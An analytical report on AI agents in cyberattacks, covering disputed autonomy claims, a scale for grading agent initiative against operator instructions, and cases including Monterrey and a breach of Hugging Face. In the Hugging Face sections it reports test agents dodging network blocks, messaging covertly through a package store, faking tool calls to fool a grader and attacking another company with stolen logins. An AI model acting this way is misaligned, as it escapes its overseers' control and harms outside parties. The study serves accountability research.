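Many security researchers doubted the report when it came out. Their most common complaint was that it contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses and attack tools that let other organizations check whether the same attackers have targeted them. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, contrasts this with a recent joint advisory on Chinese espionage from US and other government agencies, which included detailed indicators. According to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), Anthropic did not answer the publication's requests for technical information.

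Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it, and Graham later told Congress that these partners included other AI labs. This reasonably answers the complaint about defense, at least for organizations with such agreements. The indicators could help confirm that the attacks happened and reveal other victims. But sharing them, whether privately or publicly, doesn't help anyone check the 80 to 90 percent figure, because a list of addresses contains no information about how much of the work Claude did.

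Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but asked to see prompts, code samples and failures, which would help in checking the percentage. CyberScoop quotes her objection that outsiders did not know which tasks AI had really sped up, compared with standard tools, or how often people had to intervene.

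Other critics pointed to Anthropic's commercial interest. A column in Semafor treated the disclosure as marketing, and Bob Rudis of the security firm GreyNoise made much the same point more bluntly in PC Gamer. Anthropic does benefit, since it recommends AI for defense and sells it, and Graham used the case to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. But Anthropic also admitted that attackers had got round its safeguards, and Graham testified that detecting them took up to two weeks after the first confirmed offensive activity. A company that only wanted to advertise Claude might also have left out the invented credentials. The commercial interest is a good reason to prefer the narrowest wording, "tactical operations", and to distrust the broader ones, but it is not evidence that the attack did not happen.

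Critics partly disagree about the automation itself. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group asked why models would give attackers what they want 90 percent of the time when other users get flattery, refusals and hallucinations (quoted in Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous*, 2025). Murray also worries about reliability but finds the automation unsurprising, because many steps in an intrusion resemble the programming tasks that Claude Code already does.

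Tentler misreads the figure. An agent can carry out 90 percent of the steps even if many of them fail, and Anthropic's account of overstated findings suggests that many did. The comparison with older tools is a stronger objection. Ars Technica reports that many researchers likened AI's contribution to that of Metasploit, a toolkit that attackers and security testers have used for decades. Anthropic says the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. The 80 to 90 percent may therefore include some work that could have been automated without AI.

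Ars Technica also asks how useful the automation was if so few attacks succeeded. Four break-ins out of 30 targets is a success rate of about 13 percent. That may be poor or quite good against large technology companies and government agencies, and there is no comparable group of human attackers with the same targets to judge it against. The success rate also doesn't measure the AI's share of the work, since an agent can do nearly all the work of an operation that mostly fails.

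### What counts as corroboration

SC Media writes that the security community usually looks for technical indicators, third-party validation and statements from government agencies to support claims like this. Several later sources that look like validation rely on Anthropic's account. Palo Alto Networks writes that the report covers "their internal identification and analysis of artifacts", where "their" refers to Anthropic, so it is not claiming to have examined the evidence itself. It also says that the AI Incident Database is independently tracking the event, but the database's entry includes press articles about Anthropic's announcement. MITRE lists the campaign in its catalogue of attack techniques, in wording close to Anthropic's. In 2026 Unit 42, which belongs to Palo Alto Networks, still cited the case as "Anthropic's reporting". Graham testified under oath, which carries more weight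 than a company web page, but his testimony is still Anthropic's account.

There is better evidence that such an operation was possible. IT Brew described how Unit 42, an outside firm, read files on another operator's exposed server and found direct evidence of a person directing agents against hundreds of targets. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that GTG-1002's methods have since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. AI agents did "nearly all of the work" in one theft of login tokens from more than 40 organizations' cloud accounts, which took about 34 hours, although Anthropic again gives no unit for that work. These cases largely remove the doubt that agents could carry out most of the steps in an attack, but they can't confirm Claude's share in September 2025.

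Anthropic could let others check the figure without naming a victim or revealing a technique. Gambit's totals of prompts and commands for the Mexican government breach were enough to calculate the AI's share of the work in several ways. With the same totals for GTG-1002, and the number of approvals and refusals for each target, other people could calculate the share themselves instead of relying on the 80 to 90 percent figure.

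## Separating what the operator wanted from what the agent chose

A full count of the commands and approvals in the 2025 espionage campaign would not show which of the agent's acts the operators had asked for. A decision ledger records who made each choice, but it lists "agent" both when the agent picks a machine from the operator's list and when it attacks a company nobody mentioned. To tell these cases apart, an analyst has to compare each consequential act with the instructions the agent had at the time.

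### A five-step scale

Suppose an operator tells an agent, "Get this firm's customer database, and don't delete anything." Each consequential act the agent then takes gets one of five grades.

| Grade | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | An instruction names the act | Copying the customer database |
| Necessary means | No instruction names the act, but the order would have failed without it | Logging in to the database server |
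| Option within an open-ended order | The act was one of several that would have served the order | Getting in through the mail server when the web server was also open |
| Unprompted | No instruction covers the act or forbids it | Copying the payroll as well |
| Against orders | An instruction forbids the act | Deleting logs to hide the theft |

Agent initiative is a consequential choice by the agent that no instruction named or required. An agent shows some initiative when it chooses among options the operator left open, for example by picking the mail server as its target. It also shows initiative when it does something unprompted, such as copying the payroll, which enlarges the crime even if the operator is pleased. An agent that deletes the logs after being told not to is also showing initiative, in this case by overriding the operator.

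The grade depends on how the analyst describes the act. Getting into the network was a necessary means, but getting in through the mail server was an option. It helps to describe each act at the level where the agent had a real alternative. If the agent had found no other way in, using the mail server was a necessary means too.

"Against orders" here means against the operator's orders. When Claude helped break into Mexican government agencies, it did things that Anthropic forbids but the operator had asked for. Grading by the vendor's rules would put almost every criminal use of a commercial model under "against orders", and the scale would no longer separate what the operator wanted from what the agent chose.

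### Matching acts to instructions

The analyst first rebuilds the instruction record, a dated list of every text that could have directed the agent. It includes the operator's prompts, the system prompt (text that the scaffold places ahead of the conversation), saved memory files and playbooks, and messages from other agents. Standing instructions are easy to miss because they may be weeks older than the attack. The list is dated because a text written after an act cannot have prompted it.

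Next, the analyst matches each act to the most specific instruction in force that covers it. If two instructions conflict, the later one normally takes precedence. Without this matching rule, the result depends mostly on how loosely the analyst reads the instructions. An analyst who matches every act to the campaign's broadest purpose, such as stealing government data, will find almost no unprompted acts, while one who insists on exact wording will count nearly every act as unprompted.

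The last step is to grade each act and give a range if the record has gaps. Missing prompts can make an agent look more independent than it was. Suppose a campaign has 40 consequential acts, and ten of them match no instruction. If the record is complete, 25 percent of the acts were unprompted or against orders. If a third of the prompts are missing, the operator may have instructed all ten, so the true figure could be zero. The missing prompts may also have prohibited some of the other 30 acts, which would raise the figure.

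### The Monterrey water utility

One victim of the Mexican government breach was the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility. Gambit asked for help from Dragos, a security company that specializes in industrial systems. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes an attempt to reach the utility's operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment.

The operator was inside the utility's office network by January 2026 and told Claude to gather intelligence across it. Claude surveyed the network and found a server with an industrial gateway, software that connects the office network to the operational side and has a web page for monitoring and control. Nobody had given Claude any background on industrial systems, but it recognized the gateway and rated it a strategically significant target. It noticed that the page asked for a single password, read the vendor's documentation,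 compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no further evidence that the attacker had got into the operational systems.

| Act | Nearest instruction | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Surveying the office network | Gather intelligence across the network | Ordered |
| Examining the server and identifying the gateway | The same | Necessary means, since a broad survey has to cover it |
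| Rating the gateway a valuable target | The same | Option within an open-ended order |
| Researching the gateway and trying to log in | The same, or none | Option or unprompted |

Claude also chose a name ending in "APEX PREDATOR" for its main attack program. The name had no effect on which systems the attack reached, so this choice doesn't need a grade.

The dispute is over whether Claude attempted the login unprompted. According to Dragos, the operator had no prior objective in industrial systems and showed no meaningful knowledge of them, which makes it less likely that the operator ordered an attack on one. Trying passwords is also a different activity from gathering intelligence, and it raised the stakes. The operator had been stealing records, whereas a working password could have opened a route towards the water supply. Dragos repeatedly describes Claude's part as independent or autonomous.

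On the other reading, the attempt was a competent way to carry out a broad order. Attackers survey a network to find out what to attack next, and Claude had been writing and running attack tools for this operator for weeks. A human hacker hired with the same brief would probably have tried the password page and expected the operator to approve. The operator's ignorance of industrial systems does not narrow the order, because a request for anything valuable includes things the person asking doesn't know are there.

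The evidence that the operator lacked interest is also weaker than it seems. Dragos could not identify the attacker or find any overlap with groups it already tracked, so it had no past activity to check for an earlier interest. It worked from more than 350 files, mostly AI-written attack scripts, which are good evidence of what ran but poor evidence of the conversation beforehand. Across the Mexican campaign, the operator typed about one prompt for every five commands. Reading documentation, building a password list and running it takes several steps, so the operator may well have typed a prompt between the discovery and the login attempt. If that prompt told the agent to try logging in, the operator ordered the attempt.

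"Option within an open-ended order" is probably the best single grade, but plausible grades range from ordered to unprompted. Gambit recovered the operator's prompts and could perhaps narrow this range by publishing the few surrounding the discovery, with technical details removed.

On both readings, the idea of targeting the gateway most likely came from Claude. This matters for estimating future harm because an operator who gives a broad order and has no industrial knowledge can end up attacking a water utility's control systems.

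### The Hugging Face breach

In the Monterrey case, the operator wanted to commit a crime, and the dispute is about how much of it he wanted. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is a harder test because no operator wanted to attack the company.

Hugging Face could not have known from its own systems what the operator had asked the models to do. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, drew on a log of more than 17,000 recorded events, but the company still did not know which model was behind the attack. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) traced the attack to an internal test of its models' hacking ability. The test prompted the models to pursue advanced exploitation, and OpenAI had deliberately reduced their tendency to refuse.

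The agents had orders to attack something. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a target program with a known weakness, and the agent must break in and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, as proof. According to METR, the instructions made clear that the agent should use only the specified weakness and would fail if it used another approach.

This was impossible for many of the targets, so the agents assigned to them searched for other ways to pass. Some found that they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages that the isolated test machines were allowed to reach. METR estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, mostly hoping to find out how the test was scored.

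| Act | Nearest instruction | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking the assigned program through the specified weakness | The task | Ordered |
| Working out the flag without breaking in | Use only the specified weakness | Against orders |
| Exchanging messages with other agents | None known | Unprompted |
| Getting round the block on internet access | The block itself | Unprompted or against orders |
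| Using strangers' login details and running code on Hugging Face's servers | The task, limited to the assigned program | Against orders, or at least unprompted |

It is debatable whether a network block counts as an instruction, because it is a setting and isn't stated in words. It seems reasonable to count it when the record shows that the agent understood it as a restriction. An agent that mistakes the block for a fault and looks for another connection has acted unprompted.

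"Against orders" is a better grade for the attack on Hugging Face than "unprompted," because the agents understood the task's limits to rule it out. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," and METR found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. A strict reader could still call the attack unprompted, because METR reports that the instructions named the permitted weakness but mentions no line that prohibited attacks on other companies.

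Messages between agents make it harder to tell which actions were instructed. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments. METR sampled 30 transcripts at random, and nine included work that traced back to the coordinator. An agent that received such an assignment may have taken it for an instruction, particularly since OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate. But nobody at OpenAI had put the coordinator in charge, so the assignments came from an agent's own initiative.

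The analyst should trace each assignment to its origin and grade the act by what they find there. The answer differs when an operator deliberately builds a group of agents, because the lead agent then passes on the operator's authority. An assignment in such a group that stays within the operator's order counts as an option at most.

Agents given the same kind of task behaved differently. One called the activity malicious and did not take part. Another kept using its stolen access but refrained from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a plan to email a researcher from a hacked account, calling it social engineering. Each act should therefore be graded separately, because a single grade for "the agents" would hide the refusals.

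The scale does not measure how much the developer did to make an act likely. OpenAI reports that no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board came from this group. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded the main model for probing systems outside its task, and that such probing became more common over one of the training runs. An instruction record would include none of this, so an act recorded as against orders can still be a predictable result of the unsolved tasks and the training.

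The scale separates cases that people tend to group together. *BlueSTAR* cites the 2025 espionage campaign and the Hugging Face breach side by side and says neither needed a skilled human operator, and a work share close to 100 percent would fit both. In the espionage campaign, as Anthropic describes it, people picked the targets and approved the break-ins, so most of the agent's acts were ordered, necessary or options. Most of the consequential acts against Hugging Face were unprompted or against orders.

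### The replay test

When the wording of an instruction leaves the grade in doubt, an experiment may help. The investigator builds an isolated copy of the environment, gives the same model the recorded instructions up to the point of the disputed act, and runs it many times. The investigator then repeats the runs without the line that may have prompted the act, and compares how often the act recurs with and without it. One run of each version would not be enough, because a model can respond differently to the same text.

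Suppose the record in a case like Monterrey contained the line "get into anything important". These invented results show what 50 runs of each version might produce.

| Login attempts with the line | Login attempts without it | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of 50 | 3 of 50 | The line was the main cause |
| 40 of 50 | 35 of 50 | The agent tends to try anyway |
| 2 of 50 | 1 of 50 | The act is rare either way, so chance played a large part |

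In the top row, the difference is 74 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13, so the conclusion is safe. In the middle row, it is 10 points with a margin of about 17, so the line may have had no effect or a moderate one. A 10-point difference would exceed its margin of error only with around 140 or more runs of each version.

The test can also show whether an act was necessary. If the agent completes the survey in 12 of the 50 runs without touching the password page, the login attempt was not necessary to complete the survey.

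However, a replay measures what caused an action, while the scale measures whether the instructions covered it. In the middle row, an operator who typed "get into anything important" did ask for the login attempt, even though the agent would probably have made it regardless. The replay result is a reason to expect the same behavior under other operators.

Replays get harder as time passes. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved. METR could not query it even during the investigation, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The environment is gone too, because Hugging Face closed the flaws the agents had used and OpenAI removed the package store from its research systems. Even a perfect copy would have to include about 1,200 agents, and because they influenced one another, a full rerun would count as only one observation.

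If a provider makes its model refuse more requests after an incident, the act may not recur in any of the runs, with or without the line. An investigator who didn't know about the change could conclude that the original act was a fluke.

Dragos does not describe replaying the Monterrey instructions. The closest equivalent for the Hugging Face breach is a test that OpenAI created afterwards to measure how often a model attacks systems outside its ExploitGym task. In preliminary experiments, the model ran either with the brief, generic prompts that OpenAI uses for research models or with the scaffold and system prompt of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, which encourages it to stay within bounds. With the Codex setup, the rate of such attacks could fall to less than 1 percent of the rate with the generic prompts.

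This is good evidence that such behavior depends heavily on the agent's setup, but it was not a replay of the recorded runs. It changed the scaffold and the prompt together, so it cannot show which of them made the difference, let alone which line. OpenAI ran its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions, over recorded runs from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. This tested only the reviewer, because the agents' behavior was already fixed in the record.

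### The agent's account of its reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but that reasoning may not be enough to establish an agent's motive. OpenAI gave METR about 1,300 transcripts that included such reasoning. No public investigation of an AI-run attack has described a richer record of reasons, and the motive was still uncertain.

METR had a model classify the apparent reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most new agents joined. The model found signs of interest in the scoring system in 97 of them, in solutions or other agents' records in 89, and in shared infrastructure or login details in 66. The average agent fell into nearly four of the seven categories, so quoting a single reason for an agent usually leaves out others.

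The two main accounts also emphasize different motives. OpenAI wrote in July that its models had broken in to obtain the test solutions. After reading the transcripts, METR thought that most of the agents mainly wanted to understand the scoring system and only about 30 percent mainly wanted the solutions, though it found the two motives often hard to separate. The scale grades acts rather than motives because the accounts broadly agree about what the agents did.

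At least 96 of the transcripts also contained tool calls that agents had faked, so the log showed one command while another ran. All the cases METR found were small tests of the technique. The agents were trying to fool an automatic grader that they believed would read their transcripts, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such grader. An agent can therefore sincerely give a reason that is based on a false belief.

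The volume of text adds further doubt, because METR's investigators could not read it all and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. For instance, one agent had used stolen access to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding label, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

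Asking the agent afterwards gives even weaker evidence. A model normally has no memory of a finished run beyond the text someone gives it, so its answer is a new interpretation of the log, and the wording of the question may affect that interpretation.

Reasoning from the time of the act is more useful for the narrower purpose of checking whether the agent had taken in an instruction. The agent that wrote that the user had authorized only the target server had plainly noticed the limit. Such an admission is stronger evidence than a justification because it conflicts with what the agent went on to do. Reasoning that doesn't mention a limit is only weak evidence that the agent missed it, since agents do not write down everything that affects their choices.

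### Silence from the operator

Suppose Claude had reported that it was about to try passwords on the gateway, and the Monterrey operator had read the message and let it continue. No instruction would cover the attempt, but it would be misleading to say the agent acted without his knowledge or consent.

Silence is reasonable evidence of consent if the operator knew about the act, could have stopped it and had time to do so. One of the agents in the Hugging Face breach posted a plan to the message board, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. Even if the other agents had had any authority to approve the plan, that was too little time for their silence to be evidence of consent.

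The best way to handle an operator's silence is to leave the grade unchanged and record what the operator knew, and when, in a new ledger column. The grade then still describes the agent's instructions, and the new column describes the operator's responsibility. Later acts of the same kind should be reviewed again, because if an operator watches an agent copy one unrequested database and says nothing, the next unrequested copy is closer to an option he has allowed.

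OpenAI's conduct before the breach shows why the dates matter. OpenAI reports that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the package store as a message board and a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. They had looked at the activity and decided to let it continue, which is more than staying silent.

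But they had seen agents misusing OpenAI's own systems, and the agents did not start using stolen Hugging Face logins for this attack until about two weeks later. During those two weeks, OpenAI took the package store offline, rebuilt it and blocked the routes it knew about, which makes it unlikely that it had consented to further misuse. OpenAI also says that the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of the agents' messages. The agents never received the staff's advice, so it doesn't change the grade of anything they did, but it is relevant to whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack.

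Courts may now have to answer that question. A public interest law group sued OpenAI in a California state court on 29 September, alleging that the company knew hundreds of agents were out of control and failed to rein them in (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). The group also argues that OpenAI is responsible for its agents' conduct, a claim the company calls without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

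California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a separate suit on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI's products lack adequate safeguards (Holtzclaw, 2026, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, says he strongly believes OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. He is probably right, but OpenAI could have had the knowledge the law group alleges, or the weak safeguards Bonta alleges, without anyone there wanting the attack.

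## Judging a claim that no human was involved

Nobody at OpenAI wanted or directed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but people there were involved in it because they had designed the test, picked the models and let a suspicious run continue. When a security company or a journalist reports that an attack involved no human, they usually mean something narrower, and they don't always explain what.

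### What the phrases can mean

"Fully automated" means that software carried out every step in some stretch of the attack, which is equally true of a worm with no AI in it. "No human in the loop" means that the agent never waited for a person's approval. Someone may still have been watching, ready to stop it, and may have used standing instructions to make many of its choices in advance. "End to end" describes how many phases the automation covered, and it means little unless the writer names the first and last phase.

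An attack can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. Suppose an agent breaks into a firm without asking anyone, then hands its access to a person who takes the data. No human was in the loop up to the break-in, but the attack was not automated end to end. If the agent had taken the data itself but paused once for a person's approval, the attack would have been automated end to end with a human in the loop. Google's six-hour credential case was not automated end to end either, because the attacker deployed the agents only after the first break-in.

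Read literally, "no human involved" means that nobody contributed anything, which is almost never true. All three phrases leave out what people contribute before, around or after the automated part.

| Human contribution | Examples | Where evidence may turn up |
|---|---|---|
| Building the system | Writing the scaffold, prompts and playbooks | Code, configuration files, comments |
| Choosing software or victims | Naming a firm, a country or a product to attack | Target lists, search terms, what the victims have in common |
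| Supplying accounts | Model access, servers, stolen passwords | Configuration files, billing records |
| Keeping it running | Restarting a crashed agent, fixing a script | Gaps in logs, edited files |
| Using the proceeds | Selling data, negotiating a ransom, moving money | Ransom chats, payment records, sales posts |

Some human contributions become less important as the operator reuses the system. If building it takes 200 hours, that is 20 hours per victim for ten victims but 12 minutes per victim for a thousand. Choosing whom to attack and what to do with the data doesn't become less important in the same way, because the operator can decide both for all thousand victims in one sentence.

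### A checklist

These questions are usually enough to find out what a claim covers:

1. Which phases did the agent complete without a person, from the first to the last?
2. Does the evidence come from real runs, or only from the system's design?
3. Would the record show a person's message or approval if there had been one?
4. Who chose the victims, and how much of that choice did they leave to the software?
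5. Who supplied the accounts, passwords and tools?
6. Which attempts succeeded, and did the agent or a person make them?
7. Who used what the attack produced?

As with any gap in the record, finding no messages from the operator on a server is weak evidence that nobody sent any.

### Google's exploit_agent

Google Threat Intelligence Group made the best-known claim of this kind in November 2026, about a system called exploit_agent. Its researchers found the system on an exposed staging server, a machine where attackers prepare and store their tools. According to Riley, exploit_agent was connected to several commercial and locally run models. It continuously compared the code of popular web applications before and after each security patch, worked out what flaw the patch had fixed, drafted an attack and launched it automatically. The server also held data stolen from victims and scripts for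 guessing passwords and planting hidden control programs on hacked websites.

Google concluded that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst there, listed the steps in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026). They were finding the flaw, writing the attack code and using it to get into organizations without authorization, with nothing after the break-in. Otto goes further, reporting that no human was in the loop at any stage of the intrusion, which would normally also include moving through the network and copying data out. Scripts for some of that later work were on the server, but the public accounts don't establish whether the agent or a person ran them.

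Others made narrower claims. Markovic (2026) wrote in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that at least one operation no longer needed a human to turn a new patch into a working attack. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that the system was "set up" to get from a published fix to an attempted break-in without a person directing each step.

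Costello's version is the safest on the public evidence because it covers only the design and the attempt. Vanderlee's may well be right too, since Google had the victims' data and could examine it. But the password-guessing scripts on the same server could have produced some of that data without exploit_agent. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Google did not disclose how many organizations the system had successfully attacked. An attack launched automatically may also fail. After the makers of PHP patched two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but Otto reports that most did not work and were probably AI-generated.

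The evidence of what people did before the run is better. The configuration file contained a Russian comment with an instruction to enter the keys for the AI models "right here, not in the chat", and Markovic reports that a comment described the keys as being for an "exploit_agent pilot". So somebody had obtained access to the models, and whoever wrote the instruction expected a person to enter the keys. If this was a pilot, somebody was probably also watching it fairly closely.

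The words "not in the chat", however, read like advice from an AI coding assistant to its user. If an assistant did write them, AI also did some of the building, and the human contribution was smaller than a custom attack system would normally imply. The use of Russian would still point to a Russian-speaking user. This is only a guess from one line, and a human developer could have written the same comment for a colleague.

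A person probably also helped choose the victims. The data pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Sites picked only because they ran a popular application would be unlikely to cluster in one country, so the operator probably chose at least the country and perhaps the sectors. The software may then have chosen the individual sites. Either the operator or a model could have chosen which applications to monitor.

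The same Google research describes other frameworks that automate much less. Riley reports that attackers used open-source security-testing agents for separate steps of live intrusions, including one against the US aerospace sector, and that another actor used a customized platform to scan organizations in Asia for weaknesses. All of these attacks used AI agents, but Google's claim that no human was involved applies only to exploit_agent.

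### Attempts and gains

The case of the operator whose agent accidentally published its own files is more informative, because Unit 42 could read the log of a real run. On 7 May 2026, the operator gave the agent a task through Telegram, a messaging app. The agent searched for systems running an AI workflow tool, found 84 and identified one that looked vulnerable, but the system's settings blocked the attack. The agent then ruled out the whole product as a target. It compared ten families of software by how many copies were online and picked a different tool, which 25,209 systems in China were running. From these it sampled about 100 addresses, checked the software version on roughly 40, and tried and failed to break into three.

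| Question | What the July 2026 report establishes |
|---|---|
| Phases covered | From choosing the software to attempted entry |
| Runs or design | A log of a real run |
| Human input visible | Only partly. Unit 42 recovered no operator message after the first task, but the agent started the file server that exposed everything in response to a Telegram command |
| Choice of victims | The agent chose the second product and narrowed the list; it is unclear who limited the search to China |
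| Accounts and tools | The operator arranged the model access and wrote the search script; the agent downloaded public attack code |
| Successes | None by the agent |
| Use of proceeds | The agent obtained nothing to use |

Unit 42 calls this "a functional, end-to-end autonomous offensive capability", but the agent never broke into any system. "End-to-end" can therefore only mean that the agent linked the stages together without help. It did make bigger choices than the agent in the 2025 espionage campaign, where people picked the targets. Every confirmed gain came from the operator's manual work, which used other flaws in other products. The operator ran commands on 11 servers and stole data from three organizations. The usual figure of three successes counts only the thefts.

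An agent's outcome share is the fraction of the campaign's confirmed successes that came from its own attempts. In this case it was 0 of 3, or 0 of 14 if running commands counts as a success. It can be very different from the agent's share of attempts. For example, if an agent attacks 450 companies and gets into nine, while its operator attacks ten and gets into three, the agent made 98 percent of the attempts but had 75 percent of the successes. Successes can be divided this way only when the agent and the person attacked different victims, so when they worked on the same one, it is better to list the success as joint.

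The agent made none of the gains in the July case, but it is not established that it made most of the attempts. Unit 42 does not divide the more than 460 targets between the agent and the operator. The manual operations for which it gives numbers cover 26 targets, so if the agent made all the other attempts, its share was about 94 percent. But the recovered session accounts for at most about 184 systems, or 40 percent of 460. If checking the software version doesn't count as an attempt to break in, the session contains about four attempts, which is less than 1 percent. The total is also uncertain, because the operator had deleted a file listing an unknown number of further targets.

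With so few real attempts, an outcome share of zero is weak evidence about the agent's ability. An agent that succeeded a quarter of the time would still fail four times in a row in about 32 percent of cases. Unit 42 argues that the agent failed narrowly, since different settings on the victims' systems would have let it in. That is fair, but finding victims with weak settings is part of an attacker's job, and the operator found them by hand.

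The manual successes may have had some AI help. Unit 42 found signs that the operator had used the coding agent Codex in the folders for developing attack code, and those folders correlated with the successful campaigns. No chat logs survived, so Unit 42 could not verify the connection. The operator also maintained a tool that used a model to pick out exploitable flaws from security announcements. The agent's outcome share is zero because the successes were manual, but the share of successes with some AI help could be anything from zero to 100 percent.

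Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking* reports that the operator turned to manual methods after the agent ran into authentication barriers. If so, the agent's failures at least helped to direct the operator's effort. Unit 42, which had the files, describes the manual operations as separate from the agent's. It also reports that the operator attacked a Malaysian government body by hand over several days, refining the attack and hiding its origin, while the agent's attacks on Chinese systems were indiscriminate. The operator seems to have reserved the most important target for manual work.

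### Three campaigns against Japan

In October 2026, TrendAI, the business security division of Trend Micro, published an analysis of three campaigns in which AI played very different roles. Trend Micro's *ARTEXだけではない* (2026) places the research in the context of a series of data leaks from Japanese websites. The title means "not only ARTEX", after an AI security-testing framework that attackers had already used in Japan and South Korea. The researchers examined three exposed servers and found no evidence that any two shared an operator. The table follows the account in The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026).

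| Campaign | Part played by AI | Reported activity |
|---|---|---|
| Agent platform, October 2026 | 44 agents divided up the work, from reconnaissance to writing reports | Tested at least 19 organizations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan |
| Human-led, 24 days in August and September | A model helped with planning and writing tools | Stole land and business records, passwords and email through a server that still had its default login |
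| Experienced operator, at least six campaigns from January to October | A model helped write tools and scripts | Attacked network equipment through known flaws and exposed passwords |

TrendAI's evidence for automation in the first campaign is that the report on each organization had the same format and an index of evidence, which looked like the output of a fixed process rather than an operator's notes. This is good evidence that software wrote the reports, but a person could still have read each one before deciding what to do next.

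The number of agents, 44, does not measure autonomy, because one agent could do the same jobs one after another, and an operator could approve the work of all 44. The platform had functions for every phase of a campaign, including stealing data, but TrendAI describes what happened to the 19 organizations as "validation activity", which means checking whether a weakness was real. So the evidence of what the platform did to these organizations covers fewer phases than it was designed to carry out.

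The clearest theft in the three cases came from the campaign that a person led. Three campaigns with different operators, targets and lengths are too few to conclude that people get better results than agents, but they show that it is risky to assume the most automated campaign did the most damage.

### Has an AI carried out an attack from end to end?

In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report found no reported case of an end-to-end attack by an AI system, and Google was also cautious for most of the year. In April, Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence work, said that fully agentic attacks on a mass scale were not yet widely seen (Mitchell, 2026, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*). In September, Google had still seen no fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets (Riley). Its "first" in November therefore means the first that Google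 had seen.

The Hugging Face breach had already contradicted the February statement in July. Agents chose the victim and got into its systems to obtain material for their own use, so the breach was "end to end" even in the widest sense. But it was not a criminal operation, and the agents had started from a hacking test that people had set.

Among criminal cases, JADEPUFFER goes furthest into the later phases, since a model apparently carried the attack through to a ransom note. But nobody outside knows who supplied the password for the main target. The evidence on exploit_agent covers the early phases, from a published patch to the break-in. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* groups seven incidents, including a campaign in Taiwan that took more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days. It also includes the operator from Unit 42's July report, whose agent never got in, so being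 on the list doesn't show that an agent completed an attack.

The February statement is clearly out of date if "end to end" means from the first action against a victim to the harm. If the term also includes choosing the victim and using the proceeds, none of these criminal cases shows that an agent did everything without human involvement.

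## Putting different incidents on one scale

Comparing these incidents requires a measure that means the same thing in each, and the published shares don't provide one. The 80 to 90 percent for the 2025 espionage campaign and the 75 percent for the Mexican government breach are shares of different things. Changing what counts as a step can also move the Mexican figure by more than the difference between the two. The only figure for the Aur0ra gang is a speed-up, not a share.

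Coding incidents by autonomy level avoids counting steps. The coder, a person or model that assigns the categories, only has to establish who stood between the system's action and its effect. This takes less evidence than estimating the agent's share of the steps, because a few log entries that show the agent waiting for an answer may be enough.

### The OECD's four levels

The OECD (2022) sorts AI systems into four levels of "action autonomy", using a typology that originated in aviation.

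| Level | Definition | What it could look like in an intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Human support (no autonomy) | The system cannot act on its output, which a person uses or ignores | A chatbot suggests a command and the operator types it |
| Human in the loop (low) | The system acts if a person agrees | The agent asks before it uses a stolen password |
| Human on the loop (medium) | The system acts unless a person vetoes | The agent goes ahead while the operator watches |
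| Human out of the loop (high) | The system acts without human involvement | The agent works overnight with nobody watching |

The levels describe systems. For instance, an OECD (2022) presentation of the framework rates a credit-scoring system as medium, with a human on the loop. That is reasonable for a bank's software, which works much the same way every day, but an attacker's agent may wait for approval in the morning and run unattended in the afternoon.

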